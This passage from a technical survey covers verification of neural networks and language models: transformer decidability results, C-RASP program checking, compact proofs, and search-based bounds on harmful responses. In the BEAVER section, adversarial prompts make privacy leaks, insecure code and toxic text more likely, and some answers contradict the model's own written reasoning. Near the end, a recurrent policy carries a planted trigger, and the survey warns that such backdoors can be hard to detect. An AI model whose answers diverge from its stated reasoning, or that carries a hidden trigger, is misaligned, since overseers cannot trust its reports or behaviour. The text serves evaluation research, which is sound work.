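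- A longer context adds words that attention can draw on at every position. A proof for a sentence on its own therefore does not apply to the same sentence within a longer text.

Replacing even one word can change the length of the input, because many language models split rare words into several pieces. A misspelling or an unusual synonym may take up more positions than the original word.

The competition's safeNLP benchmark avoids the problem of length by working with embeddings of whole sentences. One of its two datasets contains questions about whether a chatbot is human, and the other contains medical queries. For each sentence that the classifier should recognise, the benchmark includes variants made by changing characters and words and by having a language model rephrase the sentence. The transformer Sentence-BERT turned each variant into a vector, which the benchmark represents with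 30 numbers. Verifiers must prove that a small feed-forward network gives the correct label everywhere in the smallest box that contains all the variants of a sentence. The box can include insertions and rewordings because every sentence becomes a vector of the same size.

In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved all 1,080 benchmark cases, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for the other 662. NeuralSAT received 86 penalties on the same cases for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, so a verifier's output can be unreliable even for a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units.

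These proofs cover only the small network, not Sentence-BERT. They guarantee the correct label for the generated variants and for any other sentence whose embedding falls inside the box. Rewordings that were not generated may fall outside it. The counterexamples are also points in the box, and some may not correspond to any sentence.

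## Properties of small transformers over all inputs

A robustness proof covers a region around one input, but some properties concern all inputs, whatever their length. For example, a transformer that checks messages might have to reject every message in which a key is not immediately followed by a value.

A counterexample to such a rule is a word (a finite sequence of symbols) that the transformer accepts although the rule forbids it. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies the simplest form of the search for one, the satisfiability problem of deciding whether the transformer accepts any word at all. A verifier that could always tell whether a transformer accepts only words with a given property could also solve this problem, because a user could choose a property that no word has. The verifier would then answer "yes" exactly when the transformer accepts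 nothing. So if satisfiability is undecidable for a class of transformers, no automatic verifier for that class can be both sound and complete.

### What can be decided

The results concern transformer encoders, which here read a whole word and return one number, with 1 meaning "accept". The basic class has four features:

- The embedding at position i, counting from 0, contains i, the sum 0 + 1 + … + i and a number for the symbol.
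- A small ReLU network computes each attention score from the dot product of a query and a key.
- Attention is hard: the positions with the highest score share the weight equally, and all others get 0.
- ReLU networks combine the results and compute the output.

| Transformers | Word length | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
| Basic class, exact numbers | unlimited | undecidable |
| Basic class, bits proportional to the logarithm of the word length | unlimited | undecidable |
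| Any class that computes its output in polynomial time | at most n | decidable |
| Fixed number of bits, positional encoding that repeats | unlimited | decidable, in NEXPTIME |
| Fixed number of bits, any embedding | unlimited | decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |

NEXPTIME contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. NEXPTIME-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, even if P = NP.

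When word length is limited to n, the problem's complexity depends on how n is counted in the input size. If n adds its full value, the problem is in NP, like the verification of ReLU networks. If n adds only its number of digits, the problem is in NEXPTIME, because a seven-digit limit already allows words of a million symbols. For any class of transformers that includes the basic class, the problem is also NP-hard in the first case and NEXPTIME-hard in the second.

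### A tiling problem inside a transformer

The undecidability proof uses a tiling problem. A tiling system lists which tiles may stand side by side and which may follow each other in a column. The problem is to decide whether tiles can fill a triangle with one tile in row 0, two in row 1 and so on, for any number of rows, from a given first tile to a given last tile. No algorithm can decide this in every case, because successive rows can represent the memory of a running program, with the last tile marking that it has halted.

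Written row by row, a tiling becomes a word. For any tiling system, Sälzer and colleagues construct a transformer that accepts exactly the words that describe correct tilings:

1. Row i starts at position 0 + 1 + … + i, a number that the embedding supplies. Two layers use these sums to work out the row and column of every tile.
2. In the third layer, three attention heads find the previous tile, the next tile, and the tile in the same column of the next row. For a tile at position k in row i, the last of these is at position k + i + 1.
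3. ReLU networks check these pairs against the rules, and they check the first and last tiles.
4. The fourth layer collects the results, and the transformer accepts if every check succeeded.

The scoring network makes step 2 possible. To find position p, it can give each position j the score −|j − p|, which is highest at j = p, so hard attention puts all its weight there.

The transformer accepts some word if and only if a correct tiling exists, so an algorithm for satisfiability would also solve the tiling problem. This reduction still works with logarithmic precision, because the numbers in the construction grow only polynomially with the length of the word. For a million tiles, the largest sum is about 5 × 10¹¹, which fits in 39 bits.

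This proof needs hard attention and left the softmax case open. In *The Counting Power of Transformers*, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) proved that satisfiability is also undecidable for softmax transformers with only two attention layers, no masking and no positional encoding. Their construction uses averaging to multiply two counts. Suppose a word has three a's, two b's and an end marker, for a length of six. If each a holds a 1 and every other position a 0, equal attention to all positions gives 3/6 everywhere. A ReLU layer keeps this value at the b's and sets it to 0 elsewhere. Averaging again gives (2 · 3/6)/6 = 6/36, the product of the two counts divided by the square of the length.

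Softmax gives equal weights when all scores are equal, so attention can compute an exact average over the positions in a word. The transformer can therefore test whether the word's letter counts solve a given polynomial equation. Hilbert's tenth problem is to find an algorithm that determines whether any such equation has a whole-number solution, and no such algorithm exists.

Encoders only read their input. Transformers that also write out intermediate steps can carry out any computation, as Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) proved for softmax attention in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*.

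### What fixed-width arithmetic changes

Real models store every number in a fixed number of bits, so these undecidability proofs do not apply to them. Limited precision also limits attention. In the standard 16-bit floating-point format, for example, if attention is spread equally over 40 million positions, each position's share rounds to 0. For the class with a repeating positional encoding, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show that any sufficiently long accepted word contains a stretch whose removal does not change the output. If such a transformer accepts anything, it therefore accepts a word whose length is at most exponential in the transformer's size. An algorithm could try every word up to that length.

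This proves decidability but does not provide a usable method. Limiting input length also makes the search finite, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ inputs of length ten, too many to check one by one.

Masking can make the problem even harder. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies transformers in which each attention head selects a single position and a fixed rule breaks ties. Satisfiability for these transformers is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory. A transformer of size polynomial in n can have a shortest accepted word of at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols, which is about 10³⁰⁸ for n = 10.

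Such a word lists the successive values of a very large binary counter. To check a digit, the transformer has to find the digit in the same place in the previous value. Masking restricts attention to earlier positions, and the tie-breaking rule selects the most recent match. The class with the exponential length bound has neither feature, so the two results do not conflict.

The hardness result holds with fixed precision too, but Bergsträßer and colleagues leave fixed-precision softmax transformers to future work. They also give a procedure that always works in principle. It translates the transformer into an LTL formula at most exponentially larger, then checks whether any word satisfies the formula.

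The hardness proofs use transformers designed to encode tilings or counters, so a sound but incomplete tool may still prove a particular property of a particular model. Bollig considers it crucial for future research to find architectures for which interesting properties are decidable. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for transformers that cannot encode large counters.

### Programs that behave like transformers

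Another approach is to verify a program instead of a set of weights. C-RASP is a small programming language for tasks that transformers can perform. A program is a list of rules, which the computer evaluates at every position of a word. The expression #φ counts the positions so far at which φ is true, a job that attention can do by averaging. The following program recognises balanced brackets, with l for a left bracket and r for a right one:

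L = #l

R = #r

V = (L < R)

D = (#V = 0) and (L = R)

V is true at positions where right brackets outnumber left ones so far, and the program accepts a word if D is true at the end. The word l r r l has two of each bracket, but V is true at the third position, so the program rejects the word.

Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, developed the first automatic verifier for C-RASP. It translates programs into Lustre, a language for embedded control software in which every variable is an infinite stream of values. The count L becomes

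L = (0 → pre(L)) + (if input = l then 1 else 0)

where pre(L) is the previous value of L and the arrow supplies 0 at the first step. An end marker followed by endless padding turns a finite word into a stream. The model checker Kind 2 then tries to prove the required property at every step.

The translation replaces each count over the whole past with a running total. This gives a small recurrent system whose state is a few integers, so an inductive invariant can cover words of every length. For example, the running totals L and R satisfy L + R = t after t symbols, because each symbol adds 1 to exactly one of them. The program accepts only if L = R, which implies t = 2L, so every accepted word has even length.

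The tool can check whether one program accepts only words that another accepts, whether two programs accept the same words, and whether a program accepts every word. If a check fails, Kind 2 returns a word as a counterexample. These questions are undecidable for C-RASP in general, so some checks may never finish.

Jiang and colleagues combined the verifier with a search that learns programs from examples by making random edits. They tested it on 18 formal languages with a 300-second time limit. In one task, the search had to find a small program equivalent to a reference program, and each counterexample from Kind 2 became a new training example. The search succeeded for 15 languages. Verification took 10 to 91 seconds per language over 4 to 27 rounds, or roughly 2 to 4 seconds per round. In the other task, the program had to fit labelled examples and accept only words that a reference program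 accepts. The search succeeded for 11 languages, with 6 to 48 seconds of verification. The programs printed in the paper have 2 to 20 rules.

For balanced brackets, learning from examples alone produced a program with 99.5% accuracy on new words. Adding the verifier to the search produced a program equivalent to the reference after 21 rounds and 69 seconds.

An equivalence proof certifies the intended property only if the reference program expresses that property correctly. The paper describes its majority language as the words with at least as many a's as b's, but the printed program accepts words with at least as many b's as a's. This may be only a misprint, but a proof of equivalence to that program would certify the opposite requirement.

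The proofs also do not cover any trained transformer. Known translations turn C-RASP programs into idealised transformers, but Jiang and colleagues know of no method that extracts a C-RASP program from a trained one. A trained transformer can behave differently from a program for the same task. For example, a three-rule program recognises one of the languages, the set of all words without the letter b, at every length. A transformer trained on words of up to 50 letters reached 97.9% accuracy on this language at those lengths, but only 84.7% on words of 101 to 150 letters.

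C-RASP can compare only linear combinations of counts, so it also cannot express some tasks that transformers learn well. *The Counting Power of Transformers* reports tests in which softmax transformers learned to recognise words where the number of b's is at most the k-th power of the number of a's. Their accuracy was about 99% for every k from 1 to 5, but C-RASP can express only the case k = 1.

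### Shorter proofs from knowing the mechanism

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a lower bound on a trained model's accuracy over all its inputs. Their proof uses an explanation from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out which algorithm a network's weights implement.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and compared 102 proof strategies on them. Each transformer had one attention head and no feed-forward network. They chose four numbers because this was the longest input for which they could still check every case. Checking all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs gave an average accuracy of 99.92%.

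The models give more attention weight to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, so a number 5 below the maximum gets about 1/480 of the maximum's weight. The order of the numbers has little effect.

Each proof has two parts. The first is a theorem, valid for any weights, that a certain computation never returns more than the model's true accuracy. The second is the result of running that computation on the actual weights, which gives a lower bound on accuracy. The proof is therefore sound even if the explanation of the model is wrong, though the bound may be weak.

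The "cubic" proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. Consider the input (12, 40, 7, 25), where 40 is the maximum and 25 is the last number. If the model is right when the other two numbers are both 12, and when they are both 7, in any order of the first three numbers, it is also right when one is 12 and the other is 7. The proof therefore has to cover only combinations of a maximum, a last number and one other number, of which there are about 87,000. For each combination, it assumes the worst possible order.

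The "sub-cubic" proofs avoid checking every triple. The attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its size and hardly at all on the last number in the input. A proof can therefore group all numbers well below the maximum and test the group using the worst values any member could contribute. If the test fails, the proof counts every input in the group as an error, even if the model gets most of them right.

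| Proof | Estimated operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified matrices | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| Simplified matrices, with cruder error bounds | 2²² | 0.0003% |

The cubic proof takes about one four-millionth of the computation needed to run every input, and its accuracy bound is less than five percentage points lower. Its advantage grows with input length. With ten numbers instead of four, there would be about 10¹⁸ inputs, while the computation estimated for the proof would grow only about sixfold. But that computation also grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, so a vocabulary of 50,000 would contribute a factor of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ by itself.

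The averaging trick shows how much a proof can lose by bounding quantities separately when they depend on each other. Suppose a margin is the sum of −10y and 10y + z, where y and z can each be 0 or 1. The sum is never negative, but minimising the two terms separately gives a lower bound of −10. The trick averages the second term over z to get 10y + 1/2, then moves this average to the first term. The first term is then always 1/2 and the remainder is at least −1/2, so the lower bound rises to 0. In the experiment, the trick doubled the proved accuracy.

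Errors also build up when a proof simplifies several matrices. The largest component of the attention-score matrix is about 620 times as large as the next, so it approximates the matrix well on its own. But if the proof simplifies each of the matrices multiplied to produce these scores, the error bound must allow for the small errors combining in the worst way. The bound is then orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the accuracy guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues regard this as the main obstacle to compact proofs. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out in practice, and suggest replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic estimates of typical behaviour.

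An accuracy bound covers all inputs but allows some failures. A bound of 95.3% leaves nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs without a proof, although the average model gets only about 13,000 wrong. Showing that the model never makes a certain mistake would require a proof for every input that could lead to that mistake.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test of explanations, because an accurate explanation should give a tight bound and a simple one should give a short proof. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to feed-forward layers, which the models of Gross and colleagues lack. The main model in the 2024 paper adds two numbers modulo 59 and has 512 ReLU neurons. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral whose exact value is known, with each neuron contributing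 one rectangle under the curve. The error then depends on the widths of the rectangles and the steepness of the curve, so a proof can bound it from the weights without running the model on all 3,481 inputs.

The time needed to compute the bound grows only in proportion to the number of weights. However, Yip and colleagues count a bound as informative if it puts the relative error below 100%, a much weaker guarantee than a correct sum. Their models also give both numbers the same fixed attention weight, so the proof does not have to deal with softmax.

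## Bounding the probability that a language model gives a bad response

Proofs over all inputs have covered only small transformers and short programs. For large language models, researchers have instead bounded the probability of a bad response to a particular prompt.

When the prompt is fixed, a verifier can run the model and read off the attention scores and softmax weights, so it does not need to bound them. The remaining uncertainty comes from random sampling. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word), picks one at random according to these probabilities, and appends it to the text. It stops when it picks a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

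The possible responses form a tree that branches at every token. Adding up the probabilities of all the bad responses would give the exact probability of a bad response, but with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens there are more than 10¹⁶⁵ sequences of 32 tokens. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) explores only the most probable part of the tree and accounts for the rest in its bounds. The results below come from the paper's November 2026 revision.

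### Two bounds from a partly explored tree

BEAVER needs a property checker, a program that reads a finished response and returns "pass" or "fail". The checker can be a list of forbidden words, a code scanner or a trained classifier, as long as it always gives the same verdict on the same response. The search works as follows:

1. It starts with the empty response, which has probability 1.
2. It selects the most probable unresolved sequence.
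3. If the sequence is unfinished, it runs the model once (a forward pass) and adds a branch for each possible next token. If the sequence is finished, it runs the checker.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no unresolved sequence has a probability above a chosen tolerance ε, or until it has used up its budget of forward passes.

The lower bound on the probability of a good response is the total probability of the finished responses that passed. The upper bound is that total plus the probability that is still unresolved. Suppose responses with a total probability of 0.6 have passed, 0.1 have failed, and 0.3 are unresolved. The probability of a good response is then between 0.6, if every unresolved response is bad, and 0.9, if every one is good. These bounds are valid whenever the search stops.

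Storing a branch for every token would take too much memory. At each step, BEAVER keeps only the most probable tokens, up to 500 or 99% of the probability, and it stores at most 10,000 unresolved sequences. It includes the probability of all dropped branches in the upper bound, as if all those responses would pass. In the example, if dropped branches make up 0.05 of the unresolved 0.3, the bounds are still 0.6 and 0.9, but further search cannot reduce the gap between them below 0.05.

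*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) describes an earlier tool, LLMCHECKER. It instead sends dropped branches to a "rest" state and uses the model checker Storm to compute the probability that a property holds in the remaining branches. If each step keeps 90% of the probability, ten steps keep only about 35%, so the model may still write biased text even when the computed probability of it is zero.

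### What the optimality theorem covers

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that always expanding the most probable unfinished sequence reaches a given tolerance ε in the fewest possible forward passes. Any verifier has to expand every unfinished sequence with a probability above ε. Adding a token never makes a sequence more probable, so this search expands all of these sequences before any others and then stops. Their probabilities add up to at most 1 at each length, so there are fewer than 1/ε of them per length. With ε = 0.001 and a limit of 32 tokens, the search needs fewer than 32,000 forward passes.

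The theorem does not limit the gap between the bounds, because thousands of branches below the tolerance can together hold much of the probability. It also does not show that expanding the most probable branch first is the quickest way to reach a verdict. Suppose the tree has one branch with probability 0.5 that splits into thousands of continuations, and another with probability 0.4 after which the model always stops. BEAVER expands the larger branch first, which leaves the gap unchanged, although expanding the smaller one would immediately narrow it by 0.4.

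BEAVER can also go below the theorem's minimum if the checker can reject a response before it is finished. In a worked example, a model writes a shell command and the checker rejects dangerous ones, such as those that delete files. With a tolerance of 0.08, the search takes 8 forward passes and gives bounds of 0.58 and 0.91. If the checker rejects dangerous commands at their first word, the search takes 5 passes and the upper bound falls to 0.83. Early rejection is sound only if no later text can undo the violation.

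### Five models and three tasks

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks:

- **Privacy.** The model sees five names with email addresses and has to supply the address for a sixth name. A response fails if it contains any of 3,294 addresses from the public archive of emails from the energy company Enron. Responses have at most 16 tokens.
- **Insecure code.** The model continues a C or C++ program that breaks off just before an insecure line. A scanner with 64 rules checks up to 32 tokens.
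- **Toxicity.** The model completes a provocative sentence in at most 32 tokens. A response fails if the classifier Detoxify gives it, or any beginning of it, a score of 0.5 or more.

Each task has 300 prompts, which combine a request with an adversarial instruction that makes a bad response more likely. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the upper bound is below 0.9, safe if the lower bound is at least 0.9, and open otherwise. The table gives the number of prompts in each category, in that order.

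| Model | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

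BEAVER settled 94% of the privacy prompts but only 54% of the code prompts. Prompts took an average of 3.5 seconds each on the privacy task, 133 on the code task and 123 on the toxicity task. With 32 prompts running in parallel, each set of 300 took less than 25 minutes.

The comparison method samples responses at random and counts the exact probability of each distinct response once. On the toxicity task, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts to be risky as sampling did across the five models, with less than a quarter of the forward passes. On the code task, it certified 1.2 times as many. On the privacy task, the two methods reached nearly the same verdicts, but sampling needed 13 times as many forward passes.

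The factor of 7.6 overstates BEAVER's advantage over sampling in general, because this baseline does not use the information in repeated or similar responses. On the toxicity task, Gemma's probability of giving a toxic response was at least 68% on average. If seven of ten random responses to a prompt are toxic, an ordinary statistical test can reject a toxicity rate of 10% or less, since such a rate would produce this result less than once in 100,000 times. Ten responses take at most 320 forward passes, while BEAVER used 595 per prompt on Gemma. Unlike BEAVER's bounds, however, the test has a small chance of error.

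### What a "safe" verdict allows

A "safe" prompt can still produce a violation in up to 10% of responses. At that rate, someone who sends the prompt 50 times has a 99.5% chance of getting at least one. A stricter standard, such as one violation in a thousand, would require the search to resolve at least 99.9% of the probability, and it falls far short of that for the smaller Qwen3 model on the code task.

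| Tolerance | Risky / safe / open | Average gap between bounds | Forward passes per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 / 24 / 176 | 0.393 | 219 |
| 0.001 | 104 / 53 / 143 | 0.247 | 1,161 |
| 0.0001 | 108 / 93 / 99 | 0.153 | 6,126 |

Lowering the tolerance tenfold takes about 5 times as many forward passes but narrows the gap by less than 40%. If this trend continued, reaching an average gap of 0.01 would take more than 10,000 times as many forward passes as in the last row.

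Good responses are hard to certify because the search has to follow them to the end, while a violation can stop the search of a branch early. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a 32-token response has a probability of 0.0008, already below the tolerance of 0.001. A 500-token response has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁹, so the search would never finish it. BEAVER also counts a response that reaches the length limit as complete, so a "safe" verdict doesn't cover what the model would write after token 32.

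The main results apply to temperature 1, the setting at which the model picks tokens with the probabilities it computes. Many deployed models favour probable tokens more strongly, which can make a prompt dangerous even if it is considered safe at temperature 1. For example, if the most probable first token has a probability of 0.08 and always leads to a bad response, while all other first tokens lead to good ones, the probability of a bad response is 0.08 at temperature 1 but rises to 1 when the model always picks the most probable token.

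BEAVER can verify such settings directly, often with less computation. With a temperature of 0.7 and at most 20 tokens to choose from at each step, 9 code prompts remained open for the same Qwen3 model instead of 144, and the search took about a quarter as many forward passes.

A certificate also depends on the probabilities the model returned in that run. Repeating a run with the same settings changed 3 to 6 of 300 verdicts, because the software that runs the model does not return exactly the same probabilities every time.

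### From one prompt to many

Each pair of bounds covers one exact prompt, and changing a single word requires a new search. To cover many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues draw a random sample and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion. For the Llama model on the code task, BEAVER certified 155 of 300 sampled prompts as risky. With 95% confidence, it would certify between 46% and 57% of the full collection as risky. That collection has 4,096 prompts, which the researchers built from 32 requests. The guarantee applies only to the collection and is statistical, although the verdict on each prompt is not.

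Open prompts may be risky too, so only the lower end of the interval also applies to the true share of risky prompts. In the Llama sample, the true share could be anywhere from 52% to 92%. The introduction to *BEAVER* reports a certified share of at least 42% for every model and task, but the published intervals support this only for privacy. The smallest lower limits are 27% for code and 14% for toxicity.

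Wadhwa and colleagues also tested whether two reasoning models give answers that follow the reasoning they write first. They sampled 50 chains of reasoning for each of 10 prompts per task and ran BEAVER on the possible answers after each chain. When the reasoning contained a decision to refuse a toxic request, the answer was risky in 6 of 103 cases for the first model and 9 of 301 for the second. When the code drafted in the reasoning passed the scanner, the answer was risky in 11 of 49 cases for the first model and 80 of 164 for the second.

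In the cases that Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the draft passed because it stopped before the insecure line, which the model then wrote in its answer. The code figures therefore do not show that the models switched from secure to insecure code. Fewer than half of the refusals received a "safe" verdict (45 of 103 and 1 of 301), because a model can phrase a refusal in many ways, each with a very small probability.

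### Searching only for harm

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) explores the same kind of tree but computes only a lower bound on the probability of harm. The method averages the model's internal vectors separately over 64 harmful and 64 harmless example responses, and the difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with harm. The search favours branches that are probable and whose internal vectors point in this direction. When the checker flags a branch, the search adds its exact probability to the bound. A poor choice of direction makes the bound smaller but still sound.

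However, the second phase of the published pseudocode does not remove a harmful branch after counting it, as a sound implementation must. It could therefore count the same branch again and push the "lower bound" above the true probability.

Nazeri and colleagues tested three open models on requests for dangerous or illegal help, with responses of up to 128 tokens. They gave their search and random sampling the same budget of 1,000 tokens. Each row in the table is a different prompt, run at temperature 1 with a choice of 10 tokens per step.

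| Model | 95% interval for harm from sampling | Lower bound from search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0 to 0.052 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Phi-4 | 0 to 0.264 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.024 to 0.207 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.006 to 0.161 | 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

When sampling finds no harmful response, it gives a lower bound of zero on the probability of harm. The search can still find a harmful response, which proves that the model can produce it and gives developers an example to train against. If the true probability in the first row were close to the search's lower bound, it would take about two million sampled responses to see one harmful case. But the search's bound can be far too low. In the last two rows, harmful responses were common enough to appear in a small sample, and sampling gave lower bounds that were at least millions of times higher.

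A lower bound on harm cannot show that a prompt is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues implemented the method themselves and ran it with BEAVER's budget on 50 prompts per task. For Gemma, it certified 13 code prompts and 20 toxicity prompts as risky, while BEAVER certified 18 and 47.

One-sided bounds are also useful for questions about whether a model copies its training text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a search for responses that nearly reproduce a training text, and reports that on small budgets it tends to find more of the total probability of such responses than sampling does. A passage that the model reproduces with a probability of at least 0.001 can contain at most nine tokens with a probability of 0.5 or less, because 0.5¹⁰ is below 0.001. In a passage of 50 tokens, at least 41 therefore have a probability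 above 0.5 and are the model's first choice, so a search among the most probable tokens is likely to find the passage.

### Statistical certification

Statistical certification needs only the model's responses, whereas BEAVER and the search for harm need its token probabilities, which companies often do not release. The user defines a distribution of prompts, draws a random sample from it, and checks one response to each prompt. The user then estimates the rate of bad responses with an error margin, as in the sampling estimates for recurrent policies. The number of samples needed does not depend on the model's size or the length of its responses.

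*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for defining such prompt distributions. In one example, a program generates simulated driving scenes in which a right turn is always possible, and asks a vision-language model whether it is. Using 200 scenes per condition, the paper certifies with 95% confidence that Qwen2-VL answers correctly 78% to 88% of the time in clear weather but only 3% to 10% of the time in heavy rain. A sample can also be a conversation with several turns, which would be far too long for BEAVER to explore.

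Chaudhary and colleagues argue that this is the strongest guarantee possible for deployed models, because local failures are inevitable among so many inputs. But the guarantee holds only for the chosen distribution, as with the random-word tests in the section on finite controllers.

### When the checker is wrong

All these bounds apply to the checker's verdicts, which may differ from human judgement. Several of the checkers that Nazeri and colleagues used look only for listed words, so they also flag a refusal that mentions one of those words. In an earlier BEAVER test on 318 toxicity prompts, raising Detoxify's threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts for Llama 3.1 from 243 to 201. Each count is correct for its threshold, but the proof cannot establish which threshold defines toxicity correctly.

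For statistical certificates, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for a checker's errors with a small set of responses that people have labelled. From this set, they estimate the true positive rate (TPR), the share of bad responses that the checker flags, and the false positive rate (FPR), the share of good responses that it flags. If the true failure rate is α, the checker flags a share of

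α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · α

Suppose a model must fail less than 10% of the time, and the checker has a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.02. If the model actually fails 12% of the time, the checker flags only about 9% of its responses, so a test that treats this flag rate as the failure rate would wrongly certify the model. The formula gives a corrected limit of 7.8% for the flag rate, which the model's 9% exceeds.

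Feng and colleagues lower the limit further because both rates are only estimates. With 10,000 responses labelled by the checker and 100 labelled by people, 20 of them bad, their formula requires a flagged share below 4.8% at 95% confidence. If the checker's error rates were known exactly, the limit would be 7.4%. Most of the safety margin therefore comes from the small size of the human-labelled set, so collecting more automatic labels would hardly reduce it. The formula also uses a normal approximation, which can be inaccurate if people have found only a few bad responses.

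This correction works for failure rates of several percent, but not for bounds on very rare harm. If the checker wrongly flags even one response in a million, a lower bound of 4 × 10⁻⁷ could come entirely from false alarms. Someone therefore has to read the flagged responses, which is practical when the search returns only a few.

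## Why a robustness certificate does not establish safe behaviour

Local robustness is easy to define for almost any network because the definition does not depend on what the network is for. For the same reason, proving that a decision is robust does not show whether it is correct or whether changing it would cause harm.

### A robot, a thermostat and a latch

A robot starts 1 metre from a wall, and its policy moves it forward 0.1 metres at every step, regardless of its sensor readings. No change to the input can alter the action, so the policy is robust for every radius ε. The robot still hits the wall after ten steps. The robustness claim is true at every step because it does not involve the robot's position.

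A thermostat that turns the heater on when the reading is below 20 degrees and off otherwise shows the reverse. At a reading of exactly 20, any decrease changes the decision, so the policy is not robust there for any ε. Suppose the room starts at 20 degrees, warms by 1 degree per step with the heater on and cools by 1 degree per step with it off, and the sensor is wrong by at most 0.5 degrees.

- At 20 degrees, the reading lies between 19.5 and 20.5. The heater may be on or off, and the next temperature is 19 or 21.
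- At 19 degrees, the reading is at most 19.5, so the heater turns on and the room returns to 20.
- At 21 degrees, the reading is at least 20.5, so the heater turns off and the room returns to 20.

The set {19, 20, 21} is therefore an inductive invariant, and the room stays between 19 and 21 degrees forever. The starting temperature matters because, from 20.4 degrees, a reading of 19.9 would turn the heater on and warm the room to 21.4. If the room can start at any temperature between 18.5 and 21.5, that wider range is the best guarantee.

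Requiring robustness at every reading would not guarantee safe behaviour. If the readings form an unbroken range, a policy with finitely many actions can be robust at all of them only if it always takes the same action, as the robot that hit the wall did.

Memory can hide a failure from robustness checks. Take a recurrent network with one hidden unit,

h_t = h_(t-1) + ReLU(x_t − 0.9),  h_0 = 0

whose policy brakes while h_t = 0 and accelerates once h_t is positive. Around a sequence held at 0.5, changes of up to 0.1 keep every input between 0.4 and 0.6. The hidden unit stays at 0 and the policy keeps braking, however long the sequence is. But a single input of 0.95 raises h to 0.05. Since h can never fall, the policy then accelerates at every later step, even if the inputs return to 0.5. This behaviour is robust too, because changing every input by up to 0.04 would still leave the trigger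 above 0.9.

If inputs can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the certified ten-step sequences make up only 0.2¹⁰, or about one ten-millionth, of all possible ones. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) warns that an attacker could even plant a trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect.

### When one step is enough

A robustness proof can establish that a single decision is safe. In the navigation example from the survey by Marzari and colleagues, if a verifier proves that the policy turns left on every sensor reading within ε of the nominal one, the robot cannot drive into the obstacle ahead at that step.

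If the nominal action is "forward", which is unsafe here, a robustness proof shows that the policy makes the same mistake on every nearby reading. A policy can also be safe without being robust, for example if it turns left on some of these readings and right on others. When the nominal action is safe, safety and robustness are equivalent only if no other action is safe.

The survey classifies verification methods by whether they are formal or probabilistic, whether they cover one step or several, and how strong their guarantee is. It also rates how readily each method applies to trained policies. Of the 17 entries in its table, 14 cover a single step. Some of the boundaries are debatable. The table lists the finite controllers of Carr and colleagues as a single-step method, although their model checker covers whole runs. The table also omits the multi-step proofs of Hosseini and colleagues.

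Some of the single-step methods map all the inputs that lead to an unsafe action, which helps developers see where to retrain. On a collision-avoidance network called VCAS, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to find this set, while an approximate one found 91% of it in 13 seconds. Even a complete map does not show which of those inputs the policy will receive.

### From one step to a whole run

Single-step proofs extend to whole runs under three further premises:

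1. The proofs cover every state and every memory that the policy can reach, with every observation the sensors can return there.
2. The environment model includes every next state that the real environment can produce.
3. The actions that the proofs permit keep the system inside an invariant that contains no forbidden state.

The third premise is false for the robot because its only action eventually takes it out of any set of safe positions. The first premise is false for the latching network with certificates around 0.5 if its environment can ever produce an input above 0.9.

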